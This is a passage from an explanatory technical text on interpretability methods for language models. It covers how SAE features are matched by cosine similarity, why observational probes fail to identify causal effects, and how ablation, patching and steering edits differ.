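The new weights on the left therefore give the same outputs as the old ones, although the activations between the two layers are different.

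Suppose a network's hidden activation vectors for two inputs are (1, 0) and (0.92, 0.39), and its output weights are (0.39, −0.92). Its outputs are then 0.39 and 0. If we multiply the second entry of each vector by ten and divide the second output weight by ten, the vectors become (1, 0) and (0.92, 3.9) and the weights become (0.39, −0.092). The outputs don't change, but the cosine between the hidden vectors falls from 0.92 to 0.23. It is even easier to change what the network computes while keeping its hidden activations identical, because this only requires changing the output weights. RSA and CKA would both give a perfect match between the hidden activations of the original and changed networks.

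Braun and colleagues also took a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. For every training image, the adjusted network predicted the same digit as it had before.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the elephant example, and similarity can be more informative when something restricts the possible solutions. Among linear networks with the smallest possible weights, RSA tracked function because the training data alone determine their table of similarities. Networks that tolerate random noise in their weights are similarly restricted. Good performance on new data imposes no such restriction, so a network's accuracy is little evidence that its similarities are meaningful. A training method that favours small weights might make them meaningful, but a researcher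 would need evidence of this for the network in question.

### Matching a known feature

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested what a high cosine similarity implies in a model small enough for its true features to be known. The model is trained to compress 32 input numbers (the true features) into 8 and then reconstruct them. Each input is zero 95% of the time, and training gives less weight to errors on later inputs. The trained model represented 22 of the inputs well and dropped the other 10.

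The next step was to train SAEs with 128 features on the 8-entry activation vectors. They used a design called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero. A good SAE had $k$ = 4, and a deliberately weak one had $k$ = 13. For each of the 22 true features, the audit picked the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the highest cosine with it, ignoring the sign. It then presented inputs containing only that true feature, ablated the matched SAE feature and computed

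$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{drop in the target output}}{\text{mean absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

Across both SAEs, features with higher cosines tended to have more specific effects, though with large exceptions (the cosine and the logarithm of the specificity correlated at $r$ = 0.657). The good SAE had a median specificity of 168.8, while the weak SAE's median was exactly zero. In the weak SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active in 500 inputs containing the true feature, so ablating them changed nothing, and the audit classed them as causally inert. Two of the good SAE's matches were also inert, despite cosines above 0.9999.

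According to the paper's abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed a cosine threshold of 0.90 were inert. This is misleading because the 77% is 17 of all 22 matches, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the threshold (at 0.92). With the weak setting, only about 11% of the true features had a match above 0.90, and most of the 17 were already poor matches by cosine similarity.

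Ignoring the sign also caused an error in the steering tests. It makes a direction and its exact opposite count as equally good matches, but steering along them has opposite effects. The first version of the code always increased the matched feature's activation. In a check where the match pointed the opposite way, this pushed the output below zero, so the model's final ReLU set it to zero and the measured effect was 0.

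The corrected code showed that the near-perfect inert matches came from true features that the small model had stored in opposed pairs along a single line. True features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The good SAE had one feature for this line. It was active on every input with true feature 1 and never on inputs with true feature 8, because SAE activations cannot be negative. Yet steering with it in reverse raised output 8 with a specificity of 310, so a feature that is useless for detecting something can still be effective for producing it.

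The audit then ran again with settings that make training exactly repeatable on one system.

| | Good SAE ($k$ = 4) | Weak SAE ($k$ = 13) |
|---|---|---|
| First audit: inert, out of all 22 matches | 2 | 17 |
| Second audit: matches with a cosine of at least 0.90, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Second audit: inert, out of those | 2 | 3 |
| Second audit: correlation of cosine with log specificity, active matches only | 0.859 | 0.471 |

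Retraining had evidently made the weak SAE much stronger. On a Windows build of the same software, one more match just above the threshold was inert, bringing the total to 4 inert matches out of 19. The figure of 17 out of 22 therefore describes one training run and is not a general rate. On the reference system, every inert match in the second audit came from an opposed pair, with a signed cosine close to −1, so someone who kept the sign would not have counted any of them as matches.

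The paper's check that requires the least work is to record whether the SAE feature is active when the true feature is present. This finds every inert match without altering the model. The audit is good evidence against relying on decoder directions alone, but weaker evidence that interventions, which the paper treats as essential, were needed to find the problem.

It is also a toy setup, with one true feature present at a time and one training run per SAE in the second audit. A small test on a published SAE for GPT-2 used 83 concepts, each with eight prompts about the concept and eight that were not. Since nobody knows GPT-2's true features, the test matched SAE features to the difference between the mean activation vectors of the two sets of prompts, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match. One of those matches was inert, but seven are too few to estimate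 how often this happens. One SAE feature was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Matching across training runs and models

Researchers have no list of true features to check against, so they often look for agreement between SAEs. If two independently trained SAEs learn the same feature, it seems more likely to come from the language model than from chance in the SAEs' training. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) reported in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models.

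Individual features agree much less. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They then paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods chose the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

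Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had accurate labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a labelling score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10.

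How much SAEs agree on features depends a good deal on their design and training. ReLU SAEs trained with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier researchers had found that smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. Larger dictionaries reduced the agreement and longer training increased it.

Two SAEs can span similar spaces with different features. In a space of four dimensions, for example, one SAE might use the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and another might use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the whole space, but the cosine between any direction in one set and any direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

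*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* supports this explanation. According to a summary by Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small subspaces that reappear across seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, BatchTopK SAEs shared 2% of their features with the reference when trained on 5 million vectors and 29% when trained on 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28% and 47%. Part of the gap may not be due to the amount of data, since two SAEs trained on identical data can also differ.

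Despite this, the small-data SAEs did almost as well as the reference at reconstruction. They also scored close to it on a test of whether ablating the features for one class of text leaves the other classes unaffected. On some other intervention tests, the scores varied with no clear relation to the amount of data. So two SAEs can share few features and still perform similarly overall.

Even paired features were not always alike. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data feature's label described medical words and the reference feature's described mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs. These are single examples from each range, but they suggest treating moderate cosines with caution.

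All these comparisons are between SAEs for the same layer of the same language model. The model computes the same thing whichever SAE we attach, so the unmatched features cannot reflect a difference in how the model works. Failing to find a feature in a second SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Features from two different models can also match just because both models were given the same text. Their decoder directions are in different spaces, so researchers often have to rely on correlated activations instead. If a trained model had a feature for the token "Stark", like the one in Heap and colleagues' randomised network, the two features would correlate strongly on any text that mentions Stark, but this would show only that both networks respond to the word.

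### One feature in many contexts

Ablating the same feature may affect the output differently on different tokens, even though its decoder direction is fixed. Ablating feature $j$ changes the reconstruction by $-z_j d_j$, which varies only in size, but the later layers combine this change with everything else in the context.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measured how much it varies. The researchers used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the activation vectors after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each context in which a feature was active, they ran the model twice, first with the SAE's full reconstruction in place of the activation vector and then with the same reconstruction minus that feature. They recorded the change $\Delta$ in the logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token. To see whether a feature's effects in $n$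 contexts pointed the same way, they took the average cosine between pairs of them:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta^{(i)}, \Delta^{(k)})$$

A value of $C$ near 1 means that ablating the feature has nearly the same effect everywhere, though the size of the effect may vary. If $C$ was low, they checked whether the effects lay along one line in opposite directions, formed a few separate groups, or stayed within a few dimensions.

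The researchers tested features for two kinds of task. The first kind depends on the prompt. In one such task, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a random string of words and copy the word that followed it. Others involve made-up labels, rules about fictional categories, or translation from a few examples. For these tasks, the researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. The second kind is factual recall, for which they chose features because changing them could alter the country the model gives for a city.

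In the TopK SAE, five features met the criterion for the prompt-based copying task and nine for the one with made-up labels. Four features met it for both, a Jaccard overlap of 0.40. When the researchers ablated all nine label features together, accuracy on the label task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average. The overlap alone could not have shown that the label features affect accuracy, and neither result shows whether the four shared features do the same thing in both tasks.

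The table shows the number of features in each category, except for 26 recall features in two rarer categories. A prompt-task feature can appear more than once if it met the criterion for several tasks.

| Features | Tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | No category fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tasks, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Factual recall, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
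| Factual recall, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Factual recall, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

Only 28 of nearly 11,000 features affected the output in one consistent direction. For the prompt-based tasks, the researchers suggest that a feature may support the same operation in different prompts while the word involved changes. For example, ablating a feature that helps the model copy would lower the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The results fit this account but don't establish it, since a feature with no fixed role could also have diffuse effects.

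The measure also covers the whole vocabulary, so two ablations that lower "France" by the same amount can have a low cosine if they shift thousands of irrelevant tokens differently. Many features fitted no category, so the table is not a full account of what features do. The researchers selected the two groups by different methods, which could account for some of the contrast between them. They also studied only one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that ablating a feature in one prompt will cause the same change in the next.

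### Reading a steering vector with an SAE

Researchers also use SAEs to compare features with vectors that did not come from an SAE. A common way to steer a model is to average its activation vectors over prompts that show a behaviour, subtract the average for prompts that don't, and add the resulting steering vector to its activations during a run. A natural way to find out what such a vector contains is to pass it through an SAE's encoder and read the labels of the most active features.

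Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that the features a sparse autoencoder returns for a steering vector can have almost nothing to do with the vector. They built a steering vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B. When they encoded it, the two most active features had activations of 95.04 and 36.34. When they encoded a vector of zeros, the same two features came first, at 89.06 and 35.94. The two vectors shared four of their five most active features, a Jaccard overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

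The cause is the encoder's biases. On ordinary text, activation vectors contain a large component that hardly changes from one prompt to the next, and the biases cancel it. Subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for another removes this component from the steering vector, so the biases have nothing to cancel and activate features by themselves. The steering vector is also much shorter than a normal activation vector, so the biases largely determine which features activate. Lengthening the vector doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't restore the missing component.

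The second difficulty is that a steering vector can reduce a feature's activation, but an SAE's encoder can only output zero or a positive number. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the set without the behaviour. The steering vector should therefore contain negative amounts of these features, which the encoder sets to zero. The encoder can also activate the wrong feature. Feature 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without the behaviour, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, so a vector that points away from feature 14004 points partly towards feature 3517. The encoder therefore activated feature 3517, although it was rarely active on either set of prompts.

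Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activation vectors for each prompt first, then subtracting the feature activations. The SAE would then process only the kind of vector it was trained on, and the differences could be negative. They left this for later work, noting that it could compound the SAE's own errors. Even a correct decomposition would only describe the vector. Finding which parts change the model's behaviour would require steering with each one separately.

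### From a match to a test

Similarity is still a reasonable way to choose what to test. In the good toy SAE, the cosine predicted specificity fairly well among matches that were active at all. Ghosh and colleagues' most closely aligned example also had the same meaning in both SAEs.

Suppose a second SAE has a feature whose cosine with the boats feature is 0.95. A researcher could first check, without intervening, that both features are active on the same passages. If they are, it is reasonable to hypothesize that they have the same effect. In that case, ablating either feature in its own SAE's reconstruction after "The ferry left the" should change the probability of "harbour" by about the same amount. If nobody has measured that change for the original feature, the match only gives the new feature the same untested label.

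## Why observational data do not fix the effect of an intervention

Suppose a researcher has recorded the boats feature's activation on thousands of prompts, along with the probability the model gave to "harbour" after each one. Many different effects of changing the feature are consistent with these records. Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if only one value of it fits the data. Guo and colleagues prove that records like these do not, in general, identify the effect of an intervention. They also measured, in four language models, how far predictions based on such records were from the actual effects.

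### Two predictions for one edit

Let $H$ be the model's activation vectors for one prompt, at the SAE's layer and at every token after the first. The later layers turn $H$ into an output $F(H)$, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. The edit is the same on every prompt in steering, but depends on how active the feature was in ablation.

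The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry of $H$ changes. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an intervention as

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. In the ferry sentence, the boats feature has an activation of 2.0 and a decoder direction of (0.8, 0.6, 0), so ablating it adds the edit (−1.6, −1.2, 0). Suppose the gradient at that token is (0.1, 0.05, −0.2). The product is −0.16 − 0.06 = −0.22, so the ablation should lower the log-probability of "harbour" by about 0.22, which would take a probability of 0.30 to about 0.24. If the same calculation gives −0.10 on a second prompt, the attribution over the two prompts is −0.16. The estimate treats the response as a straight line, so it is reliable for small edits and may fail for large ones.

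Someone who has only the records needs another way to predict the effect, and the simplest is to fit a line. Let $s = d \cdot x$ measure how far the activation vector $x$ at one token extends along the feature's decoder direction $d$, and let $Y$ be the recorded output. The slope of the fitted line and the change that this probe implies are

$$\beta = \frac{\text{cov}(s, Y)}{\text{var}(s)}, \qquad \rho(\Delta) = \beta \times (\text{average change in } s \text{ due to the edit})$$

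If the slope is 0.5 and ablating the boats feature lowers $s$ by 1.5 on average, the probe implies a change of −0.75, while the attribution is −0.16. Researchers who rank features by correlation rarely make such a prediction explicitly. Guo and colleagues use the probe because a ranking does not estimate how much the output will change, and because rescaling a single feature's correlation gives the slope $\beta$.

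### Two models with the same records

The proof constructs a second model that would have produced the same records. Suppose two prompts have activation vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. The later layers might compute $F(x) = x_1$, the first entry, or $G(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$, which gives the same outputs because the second entry is zero on both prompts. Every correlation, rank test or probe coefficient is therefore the same for $F$ and $G$. But steering by adding (0, 0.1) to the activations has no effect under $F$ and raises the output by 0.5 under $G$. Replacing the 5 with another number can produce an effect of any size, in either direction.

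The general argument has the same form. Let $V$ contain every direction that we can build by scaling and adding the differences between observed activations. Take a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to all of $V$ and an observed activation $x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

For any observed $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the records stay the same. But the gradient changes by $\zeta$ everywhere, and the attribution changes by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies in $V$, we can give the attribution any value by choosing $\zeta$. The effect of the full edit changes by the same amount, so the problem isn't limited to the straight-line estimate.

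In practice, steering edits lie almost entirely outside $V$. With $n$ prompts, $V$ has at most $n - 1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group in their evaluation had more than 11 prompts. $V$ therefore had at most 10 dimensions, while an activation vector in their models has between 768 and 4,096 entries. For the median feature, more than 99.9% of the length of the steering edit lay outside $V$. This result depends on the prompts they sampled, and a larger collection would cover more directions.

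The proof also assumes that if $F$ is a possible response, so is $F$ plus any linear term. Assuming that the response curves only gently doesn't rule out these added terms, because a linear term has no curvature. A limit on the slope would narrow the range of possible effects. If we knew that the coefficient of $x_2$ in the example was between −1 and 1, steering by (0, 0.1) could change the output by at most 0.1 either way. But such a limit would have to come from knowledge of the network, since the records don't contain it.

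The proposition implies that a feature that correlates with an output is not guaranteed to affect it. But trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and in them such features might still usually affect the output.

### Why a gradient is extra information

At either prompt in the example, the gradient is (1, 0) under $F$ and (1, 5) under $G$. The records are identical under both, so the gradient cannot be calculated from the records alone. A backward pass calculates it from the weights of the later layers, applying the chain rule from the output back to $H$. This gives the slope in every direction, including directions in which the prompts do not vary.

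Attribution describes how the output would respond to activations that the model did not have. It can be mistaken for another statistic from an unaltered run because computing a gradient doesn't require changing the model's activations. Guo and colleagues checked the gradients in each model against very small actual edits, along 100 feature directions and 20 gradient directions, and the two agreed. Someone with only saved activations and outputs, and no weights, could neither compute the gradients nor test the edits.

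So the effect of an edit is far from unknowable to a researcher who has the weights.

### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues also show that the difference between the two predictions is always the sum of three parts:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = \text{curvature} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{covariance}$$

They give a small example of each. The last column of the table is the change in the output from making the whole edit, averaged over prompts.

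| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the curvature case, the outputs are −1 and 1, and the line through the two points has a slope of 1. The curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The probe measures the average slope between the prompts, while the effect of a small push depends on the slope at the prompt where it is applied.

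In the omitted-variable case, the activation has two entries that are always equal in the observed data, and the output is a copy of the second. A probe on the first entry shows the output rising by 1 whenever that entry does, so it predicts that adding 1 to the entry will add 1 to the output. The true effect is zero, because the edit leaves the second entry unchanged. The data would be the same if the output were a copy of the first entry, but the true effect would then be 1. For the boats feature, the second entry could be a feature for the sea that is active on all the same prompts.

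The covariance case involves an ablation, whose size varies from prompt to prompt. The edit is 0 on the half of the prompts where the feature is inactive and −2 on the half where it is active, so it averages −1. The gradient, $x/2$, is 0 on the inactive half and 1 on the active half, so it averages 0.5. Because the edit is largest where the output is most sensitive, the average of the products of edit and gradient is −1, while the product of their averages is −0.5. Steering avoids this problem because its edit is the same on every prompt.

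The last row also shows that attribution can overestimate the effect of an ablation. Full ablation changes the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The probe's estimate happens to match this, but the attribution is twice as large because the response flattens as the activation falls.

In real SAEs, omitted variables often arise because a probe reads only one token. In "The ferry left the", the boats feature is active on "ferry" and inactive on the final "the". A probe that reads only the final token therefore implies that ablating the feature changes nothing, no matter how much later layers use its activation on "ferry". Guo and colleagues tested feature–task pairs on GPT-2 and two Gemma models. For 29% to 37% of the pairs, the probe implied that ablating the feature would change little or nothing, even though the ablation's attribution was non-negligible.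 In nearly all of these pairs, the feature was never active on the final token.

Averaging over the prompt's tokens largely fixes this. Depending on the model, the probe could not register 9% to 53% of ablations at all before averaging, and 2% or less after. But the averaged probes still overstated the effects. The attribution was typically 6% to 30% of the change the probes implied, and it had the opposite sign in 16% to 54% of cases.

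### The gap in four language models

In their main experiments, Guo and colleagues used one published SAE at one layer of each of four models. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, the observational method behind the Turkish example. FDFI scores each feature's importance for predicting the output while accounting for correlations between features. They then measured effects on 1,755 other prompts.

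The table's second column compares the attribution of a steering edit with the probe's slope, as a median over feature-task pairs. The other columns compare each method's predictions with the effects measured when the researchers ablated one feature at a time.

| Model | Attribution as a share of probe slope | Right sign: gradient | Right sign: probe | Correlation with effect: gradient | Correlation with effect: probe |
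|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's estimate was therefore typically more than 20 times the actual effect of a small steering push. Noise from estimating a slope with few prompts could exaggerate this gap. To check, Guo and colleagues simulated 20,000 sets of results for each model in which the true slope equalled the attribution. None had a median ratio as low as the observed one.

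The probe's scores of 17% to 35% are below chance mainly because a prediction of zero counts as the wrong sign, and the probe often predicts zero for features that are inactive on the last token. Steering at the last token gives a fairer comparison. When the push was as large as the feature's maximum activation, the probe's slope had the right sign for 65% to 83% of pairs, and the attribution had the right sign for 95% to 98%. The observational estimate contained some information about the direction of the effect but little about its size.

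In another test, attribution matched the effect of very small steering pushes almost perfectly for all 380 pairs. This is only weak support for attribution, because it uses a gradient, which is by definition the effect of a tiny push, and these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Attribution did worse on larger pushes, which are a harder test. At the feature's maximum activation, it was off by more than half of its own size for 4% to 24% of pairs. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of pairs.

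Attribution also helped to choose features, but less so under stronger steering. Across 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues counted how often each method gave its top rank to the feature with the largest response to steering. With steering at the maximum activation, attribution succeeded 16 times, FDFI three times and the probe slope once, while random choice would average 3.3. At five times the maximum, attribution succeeded only five times.

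They also ablated sets of up to ten features together. In all 28 combinations, sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. The comparison with FDFI was less clear. Attribution did better on three models, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger effect on average, by 0.21 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability. The uncertainty interval for attribution's overall advantage over FDFI included zero. The test itself also favoured attribution, because the attribution sets were those with the largest predicted change and the test measured the size of the change but ignored its direction, which matters to someone trying to correct a model's answers.

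Each model was tested at only one layer, so the gap between the probe slope and the attribution may differ at other layers, and the steering ratio for Llama is based on only 23 pairs. Still, the gap appeared in all four models and was far too large for differences of a few percentage points to matter.

### When the straight-line estimate fails

Researchers had been using the same calculation for patching and called it attribution patching. If a component's activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on another, the edit is $\delta = a' - a$ and the estimated effect is $\delta \cdot \nabla F(a)$. *AtP* (2024) describes this as a first-order Taylor expansion, which keeps only the straight-line part of the response. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) defines the error as the true change minus the estimate and proposes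 a correction that accounts for curvature.

The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between a model's components and found a weak relationship ($R^2$ = 0.27), with estimated effects about twice the measured ones. In the outliers it examined, the response flattened between the two activations, as in the ablation example above. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), the four GPT-2 components with the largest errors accounted for 80% of the total error, so measuring a few effects directly could remove much of it. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects ($r$ = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

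One remedy is to average the gradient along the path of the edit. For an edit from $a$ to $b$ in $T$ steps, a formula in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) amounts to

$$F(b) - F(a) \approx (b - a) \cdot \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla F\!\left(a + \tfrac{i - 0.5}{T}(b - a)\right)$$

In the ablation example, when the activation is 2 and the output is $x^2/4$, the gradient at the start is 1 and the estimate is −2. With a single step, the formula instead uses the gradient at the midpoint, $x = 1$, which is 0.5 and gives the correct effect of −1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found that midpoint gradients usually came closer to the true effect than gradients at the starting point. But calculating midpoint gradients is already an intervention, because it means running the later layers on activations that no prompt produced.

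### What would let observation identify an effect

Epidemiologists often have to estimate causal effects from records, and they do so by making assumptions. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a commonly used set of three that is sufficient:

- consistency, which means that the recorded cases show the effect of the same action that the researcher wants to know about;
- exchangeability, which means that cases with the same values of the measured confounds are otherwise comparable;
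- positivity, which means that each value of the cause can occur with each combination of confounds.

If these conditions hold, a researcher can compare cases in which the confounds have the same values, then average the differences, weighted by how common each combination of values is. This is back-door adjustment, and it gives the second of the two sums in the barometer example. However, a perfectly accurate barometer would violate positivity, because no two days with the same air pressure would have different readings to compare.

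SAE features have the same problem. Exchangeability is unusually easy to satisfy inside a network, because a researcher can record everything in the earlier layers that might influence both the feature and the output. But the feature's activation is a fixed function of those layers, so once we hold them constant, the boats feature has only one possible value. We therefore never observe the same "ferry" with the feature switched off.

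*Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, 2021) considers a confound that is a function of the observed data. Exchangeability then holds but positivity fails, and causal effects cannot be estimated in general, though they can be under special conditions. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) shows that positivity also fails when there are enough recorded causes to reconstruct the confound. Thousands of SAE features could well be enough to reconstruct a passage's topic. Each pattern of features would then occur with only one topic, so one could not separate the effect of the pattern from that of the topic.

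A researcher could instead adjust for only a few things, such as topic and prompt format. Positivity might then hold, because the boats feature varies among passages about travel, but exchangeability probably wouldn't, because those passages also differ in many other features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk for activations that predict refusals, since something in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusals. Adjusting for more of the earlier layers addresses that risk but brings back the problem with positivity.

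Other methods rely on assumptions about the response or the activations. If prompts varied the activations in every direction, the records would in principle determine $F$ in the region they covered, including its slopes. For ten-token prompts on GPT-2, $H$ has 9 × 768 = 6,912 entries, so covering every direction would take at least 6,913 prompts. Estimating a curved response would take many more. Guo and colleagues had 8,828 prompts across all eleven tasks.

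A regression on all the entries of $H$ would give the right effect for any edit within $V$ if the response were linear, but this is hard to assume when several layers of attention and nonlinear functions separate the feature from the output. The same regression would recover the average gradient even for a nonlinear response if the activations followed a Gaussian distribution with some variation in every direction. But SAEs rest on the idea that only a few features are active at a time, which suggests a distribution far from Gaussian. A probe on one feature could still be wrong because of omitted variables.

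Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers who make causal claims should state such assumptions and test at least one, as economists do. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in 30 further papers, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they could not have seen one. A researcher who claimed from a correlation alone that the boats feature raises the probability of "harbour" would have to state at least the assumptions that the prompts vary the feature separately from everything else that affects "harbour", and that the response is nearly linear over the range of the edit.

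## What ablation, patching and steering add

A researcher who changes the feature and reruns the model needs neither assumption, because the second run gives the probability of "harbour" after the edit. But the result applies only to that edit, and there are several ways to edit a feature.

### Five ways to edit a feature

The procedure is the same each time. The researcher runs the model as far as the SAE's layer, uses the encoder to find the feature's activation $z_i$, replaces it with a new value $v$, and lets the later layers finish the run. For the activation vector, this means

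$$x' = x + (v - z_i)\,d_i$$

The edits differ in the choice of $v$:

- Zero ablation sets $v$ to 0.
- Mean ablation sets $v$ to the feature's average activation over a reference set of prompts.
- Patching sets $v$ to the feature's activation at the matching token of another prompt.
- Clamping sets $v$ to the same fixed number on every token.
- Steering sets $v$ to $z_i + \alpha$, so it adds $\alpha d_i$ whatever the feature's activation was. The number $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient.

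The table shows each edit applied to two tokens of "The ferry left the harbour". We assume that the boats feature has an average activation of 0.4 on the reference prompts, and that in "The lorry left the harbour" its activation is 0.2 on "lorry" and 0 on "left".

| Edit | Activation vector on "ferry" | Activation vector on "left" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.2, −0.4) |
| Zero ablation | (0.4, −0.2, 0.5) | unchanged |
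| Mean ablation | (0.72, 0.04, 0.5) | (0.62, 0.44, −0.4) |
| Patching from the lorry sentence | (0.56, −0.08, 0.5) | unchanged |
| Clamping to 6 | (5.2, 3.4, 0.5) | (5.1, 3.8, −0.4) |
| Steering with a coefficient of 4 | (5.2, 3.4, 0.5) | (3.5, 2.6, −0.4) |

Zero ablation has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, but mean ablation turns the feature on slightly there. Clamping to 6 and steering by 4 have the same effect on "ferry", where the activation was already 2, but different effects on "left", where it was 0.

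### Choices that change the result

The formula starts from $x$, so it keeps the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Some researchers instead pass the edited activations through the decoder and give the model the result, which loses that part. Zero ablation on "ferry" then gives (0.3, 0, 0.4) instead of (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). Some of the change in the model's output may come from losing that part, so the fair comparison is with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction.

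An SAE's reconstruction error can matter a great deal. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the SAEs that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so the error could be as much as 35%. They kept the error when they edited features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had smaller errors in the small model Pythia-70M, between 1% and 15% of the variance, but removing them from the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) still severely disrupted the model.

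The layer being edited determines how much computation follows the edit. A change at the middle layer passes through the remaining half of the model, whose layers can amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused, while one at the last layer passes only through the step that turns the activation vector into scores for the next token.

Researchers also choose which tokens to edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token, which is a much larger change to the model than editing one word of the prompt.

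Coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because the units vary. Templeton and colleagues gave clamped values as multiples of the feature's highest recorded activation. They usually had to exceed that maximum to get an interesting result. They suspected this was because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

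### Necessity, sufficiency and dose–response

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for some behaviour on the tested prompts. If the probability of "harbour" falls when a researcher ablates the boats feature, the prediction depended on the feature's activation in that run. If it doesn't fall, the feature may still contribute, since other features can sometimes compensate for its absence.

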